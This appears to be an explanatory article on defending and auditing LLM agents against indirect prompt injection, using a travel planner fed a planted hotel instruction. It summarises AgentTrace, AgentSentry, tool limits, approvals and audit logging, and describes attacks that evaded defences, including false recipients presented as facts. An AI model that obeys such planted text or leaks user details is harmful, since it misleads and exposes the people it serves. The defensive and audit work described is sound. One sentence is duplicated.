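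AgentTrace compares what it sees with a profile of each candidate model. If E is the outcome of the first attempt and r₁, r₂ and so on are the repairs, the probability of that behaviour from model M is

P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the strings, adjusting so that long series of retries don't dominate, and picks the model with the highest total.

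The candidates were GPT-4o and five open-weight models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. AgentTrace identified the right one 65.2% of the time with one string, 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with 50. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Using only the first attempt, AgentTrace was right 66.8% of the time and couldn't distinguish two sizes of the same model, so the repairs provided much of the evidence.

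This method relies on grey-box access, because the auditor sees tool arguments and error messages, although the paper calls it black-box. A customer with only a chat window couldn't use it. It also assumes that the rest of the agent's software stays the same, and it won't work well if that software cleans up tool inputs or stops after the first error. All six models are old by late 2026, and AgentTrace would label any other model as one of them.

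A buyer should be careful about accusing a vendor on this evidence. AgentTrace mistook the real GPT-4o for another model in 2% of trials. If 10 out of 1,000 vendors had switched models, the test would correctly flag at most those 10 and wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 honest ones. Repeating the test with new strings would help, but the paper doesn't measure how much, because all its 50-string trials used the same 50 strings.

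### Guarding an agent that runs its own tools

A developer who finds that planted text can manipulate an agent can do more about it if the tools run on the developer's own server. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this arrangement. It treats the model as a black box, while the developer's own local software stores the conversation, runs the tools and carries out actions.

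Suppose the two-person firm runs the planner this way, and the page reader has just returned the station notices with the planted line about the hotel. AgentSentry works as follows:

1. It saves the state of the conversation at that point.
2. The model proposes its next action, which is to look up a route with a stop at the hotel. The software doesn't run it yet.
3. AgentSentry replaces the customer's question with a fixed audit question. This asks the model whether the retrieved text tries to direct the agent, which passages do so, and what action they would lead to.
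4. It deletes those passages from a copy of the notices and keeps the rest, such as a warning about a strike.
5. It asks the model for its next action again, using the cleaned notices, once with the customer's question and once with the audit question.

None of these extra runs has any effect outside the software. In this example they might give:

| | Original notices | Cleaned notices |
|---|---|---|
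| Customer's question | Look up a route by way of the hotel | Look up a direct route |
| Audit question | Look up a route by way of the hotel | No action |

AgentSentry's score for each row is how often the suspicious action appears with the original notices minus how often it appears with the cleaned ones. In the published set-up each combination counts once, so both scores here are 1 − 0 = 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both scores are above zero. If the customer had asked to stay at that hotel, the model would have proposed the stop even with the cleaned notices. The score for the first row would then be 1 − 1 = 0, and this check would let the action through.

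Two more rules cover slower attacks. One detects a gradual shift over three tool results, and the other detects an action that an earlier planted passage called for. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned notices. AgentSentry then allows an outside action only if the developer's policy permits that tool and if sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from the user's request or another source that AgentSentry accepts.

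Zhang and colleagues tried 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, the average success rate was between 26% and 39%. With the AgentSentry defence, no attack succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39% for attacks of this kind. Agents protected by AgentSentry completed the user's task in 76.1% of attacked cases on average, and AgentSentry interfered with 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Of the other defences, the one with the highest task completion under attack let through between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks.

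Cleaning the text and continuing was important for usefulness. In one part of the benchmark, a version that stopped at each alarm also blocked every attack but completed only 55% of the tasks, compared with 92% for the full version.

AgentSentry was less reliable in harder tests. On 96 longer workflows, where the planted text took effect many steps later or came in pieces, 11 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with nine of 96 harmless workflows. The researchers also wrote attacks that targeted its mechanism. Two of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent also got past AgentSentry, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry looks for instructions, so it would have the same difficulty with a station notice that gave the wrong telephone number for booking assistance.

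With the extra runs, harmless tasks also took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens. Newer models may add a complication that the paper doesn't test. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models reject or drop encrypted reasoning if someone edits the conversation before it, and AgentSentry's audit question replaces the user's message. The model might therefore have to work without its earlier reasoning in runs with that question, which could change what it proposes.

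If someone else hosts the whole agent, a customer can't install AgentSentry. The booking site can't save the planner's state, edit the notices it has just read, or hold back its next tool call. If the planner runs on Coze, the two-person firm can't do these things either, although Coze could do them for every application it hosts.

### Guarding an agent that someone else runs

The booking site can control only what it sends to the planner, what it does with the answers, and what it lets the planner access.

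The site can filter messages in both directions. A filter on customers' questions won't catch the line planted in the notices, because the planner fetches those itself and they never pass through the site. A filter on answers is more useful, since ordinary software could reject any route with an overnight stop that the customer didn't ask for. But it wouldn't detect that the planner had sent the customer's details to a stranger before returning a normal route.

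Filters on tool results would catch more, but only the party that runs the tools can install them, and the filters can also stop the agent from completing harmless tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' VeriGrey tests, a detector that read every tool result cut the attacks' success rate on GPT-4.1 from 69.7% to 21.6%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 85.0% to 50.4%.

Limiting which tools the agent could use gave better results in the same tests. Before starting work, the model listed the tools the task needed, and the software blocked the rest. Attacks then succeeded 17.4% of the time, and the agent still completed 81.7% of harmless tasks. But the method doesn't suit every model. In Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry tests, an agent on Qwen3-Max with this kind of filter completed only 6% of harmless tasks.

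The booking site can choose which accounts and data to give the planner, though not which tools the planner has. If the planner can check seat availability but can't charge a card, planted text can't make it buy anything through the site. Wang and colleagues point out that restricting an agent's tools doesn't prevent misuse of the tools it still has. Limits on access have the same weakness, since an agent allowed to email customers can still send them the wrong email.

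The third option is to require approval before an action takes effect. The planner could propose a booking, which the site would make only after the customer confirmed the route and price. The site's own software should enforce this rule, because an agent that enforces its own approvals may lose them, as happened with ChatGPT's Agent Builder. Approval works well for a few important decisions, but if people have to approve forty small steps, many will stop reading them.

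The following table ranks the ways to test and guard an agent by the access they need.

| Access | Testing | Guarding |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and final outputs | Known attacks; fuzzing by success or failure (AgentVigil) | Filters on questions and answers; fewer permissions; approval outside the agent |
| Tool calls as well | Fuzzing by tool sequence, if the tester can plant text; checking the model (AgentTrace) | Alerts about unusual tool calls, perhaps too late to stop them |
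| Control of the software that runs the tools | VeriGrey as published | Filters on tool results; blocking unneeded tools; AgentSentry |
| Model weights | Attacks calculated from the model's internals | Retraining the model |

### Investigating an incident

Suppose a customer complains that the planner sent her to the hotel last Friday. The site can run a fuzzer and may find that planted text could have caused this, but the test won't show whether it did. Someone may have removed the planted text since then, and the planner may now run on a different model.

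To find the cause of an incident, an investigator needs records from the time. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list records that help with prompt injection, including which documents the agent retrieved, where each came from and how recent it was, the form of each tool's result, and where outside text sat in the model's input. They argue that rigorous audit logging is infeasible with purely black-box access, and that testing before release can't replace it because new attacks appear once an application is in use.

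The same paper cites an earlier and broader case for giving auditors more access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give several reasons why testing inputs and outputs isn't enough:

- A system accepts far too many possible inputs for auditors to try more than a small fraction of them.
- Auditors can't examine the parts separately. If the planner ignores a planted line, the site can't tell whether the model resisted it or a filter happened to recognise the wording.
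- A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them without correcting the fault.
- Explanations of a system's behaviour that rely only on its outputs are often wrong.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Their argument is mainly about models. For the hotel complaint, a record of the pages the planner read would probably be much more useful than its weights.

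*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to meeting this need. It recommends that developers keep a record of an agent's API calls, the information each tool returned, and how the agent got access to each tool, including whose credentials it used.

It recommends that developers record an agent's API calls, the information each tool returned, and how the agent got access to each tool, including whose credentials it used.

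Even a detailed log may not show what caused a security incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) examines an incident in GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that searches for material and writes reports. The log showed the user's task, the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model, but not which function had let the poisoned content in. The analyst then ran an automated search of the source code, which produced 1,895 candidates to check by hand. An outsider investigating a hosted agent wouldn't have the source code to search.

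### The case against wider access

Developers have a good reason to resist sharing an agent's execution traces, since competitors can copy its working methods from them. Some companies have also argued that auditors don't need to look inside a system. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

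*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box testing, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the system itself and not just its documentation. Auditors can easily repeat black-box tests, which work regardless of the system's internals and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Its point about repeating tests applies better to models than to agents, because the web pages and tools an agent relies on can change from day to day.

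Fuzzing results support black-box testing as a way to find weaknesses. Without the tool record, VeriGrey still reached 59.6% of the attacker's goals on GPT-4.1, compared with 70.7% with it. The argument for wider access is much stronger after an incident, because new tests cannot recover what the planner read during the incident.

### Restricted logs for auditors

Auditors can get more access without everyone else getting it too. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run their analyses without copying the model, secure rooms where they can work on sensitive material, and legal duties like those auditors in other industries already have. Zhang and colleagues, in their monitoring paper, ask cloud providers to offer a standard interface that reveals only what an investigation needs. Neither paper tests its proposals in a real dispute.

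A restricted log could work quite well for indirect prompt injection, because much of the evidence isn't the developer's secret. The planted line came from a public web page. An auditor could find it in a log that gave the time, the name of each tool, the address of each page and the text that came back. The log could leave out the system prompt, the wheelchair skill and the rows from the walking-time spreadsheet. If the mistake was in the spreadsheet, the auditor would also need to see those rows, perhaps in a secure room.

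The platform would have to keep the text itself for a while. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording a hash of each retrieved passage, a short code that changes if the text does. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the notices matched what the planner had read, but couldn't use it to recover the planted line if nobody had saved a copy.

A log like this creates a privacy risk because it also contains customers' questions. The same paper gives the example of a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number in plain text. The platform should remove such details before it stores anything, record who reads the log, and delete old entries. If it deletes them after a week, however, they will be gone when a customer complains after a month's holiday.

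The auditor also has to trust the platform, which writes the log and may itself be at fault. The platform could send the auditor a hash of each day's log at the end of that day, so the auditor could detect later changes. The hashes wouldn't reveal anything the platform had left out from the start.

The booking site would need the right to call in the auditor, and it would have more bargaining power to get that right before it embeds the planner than after the first complaint.
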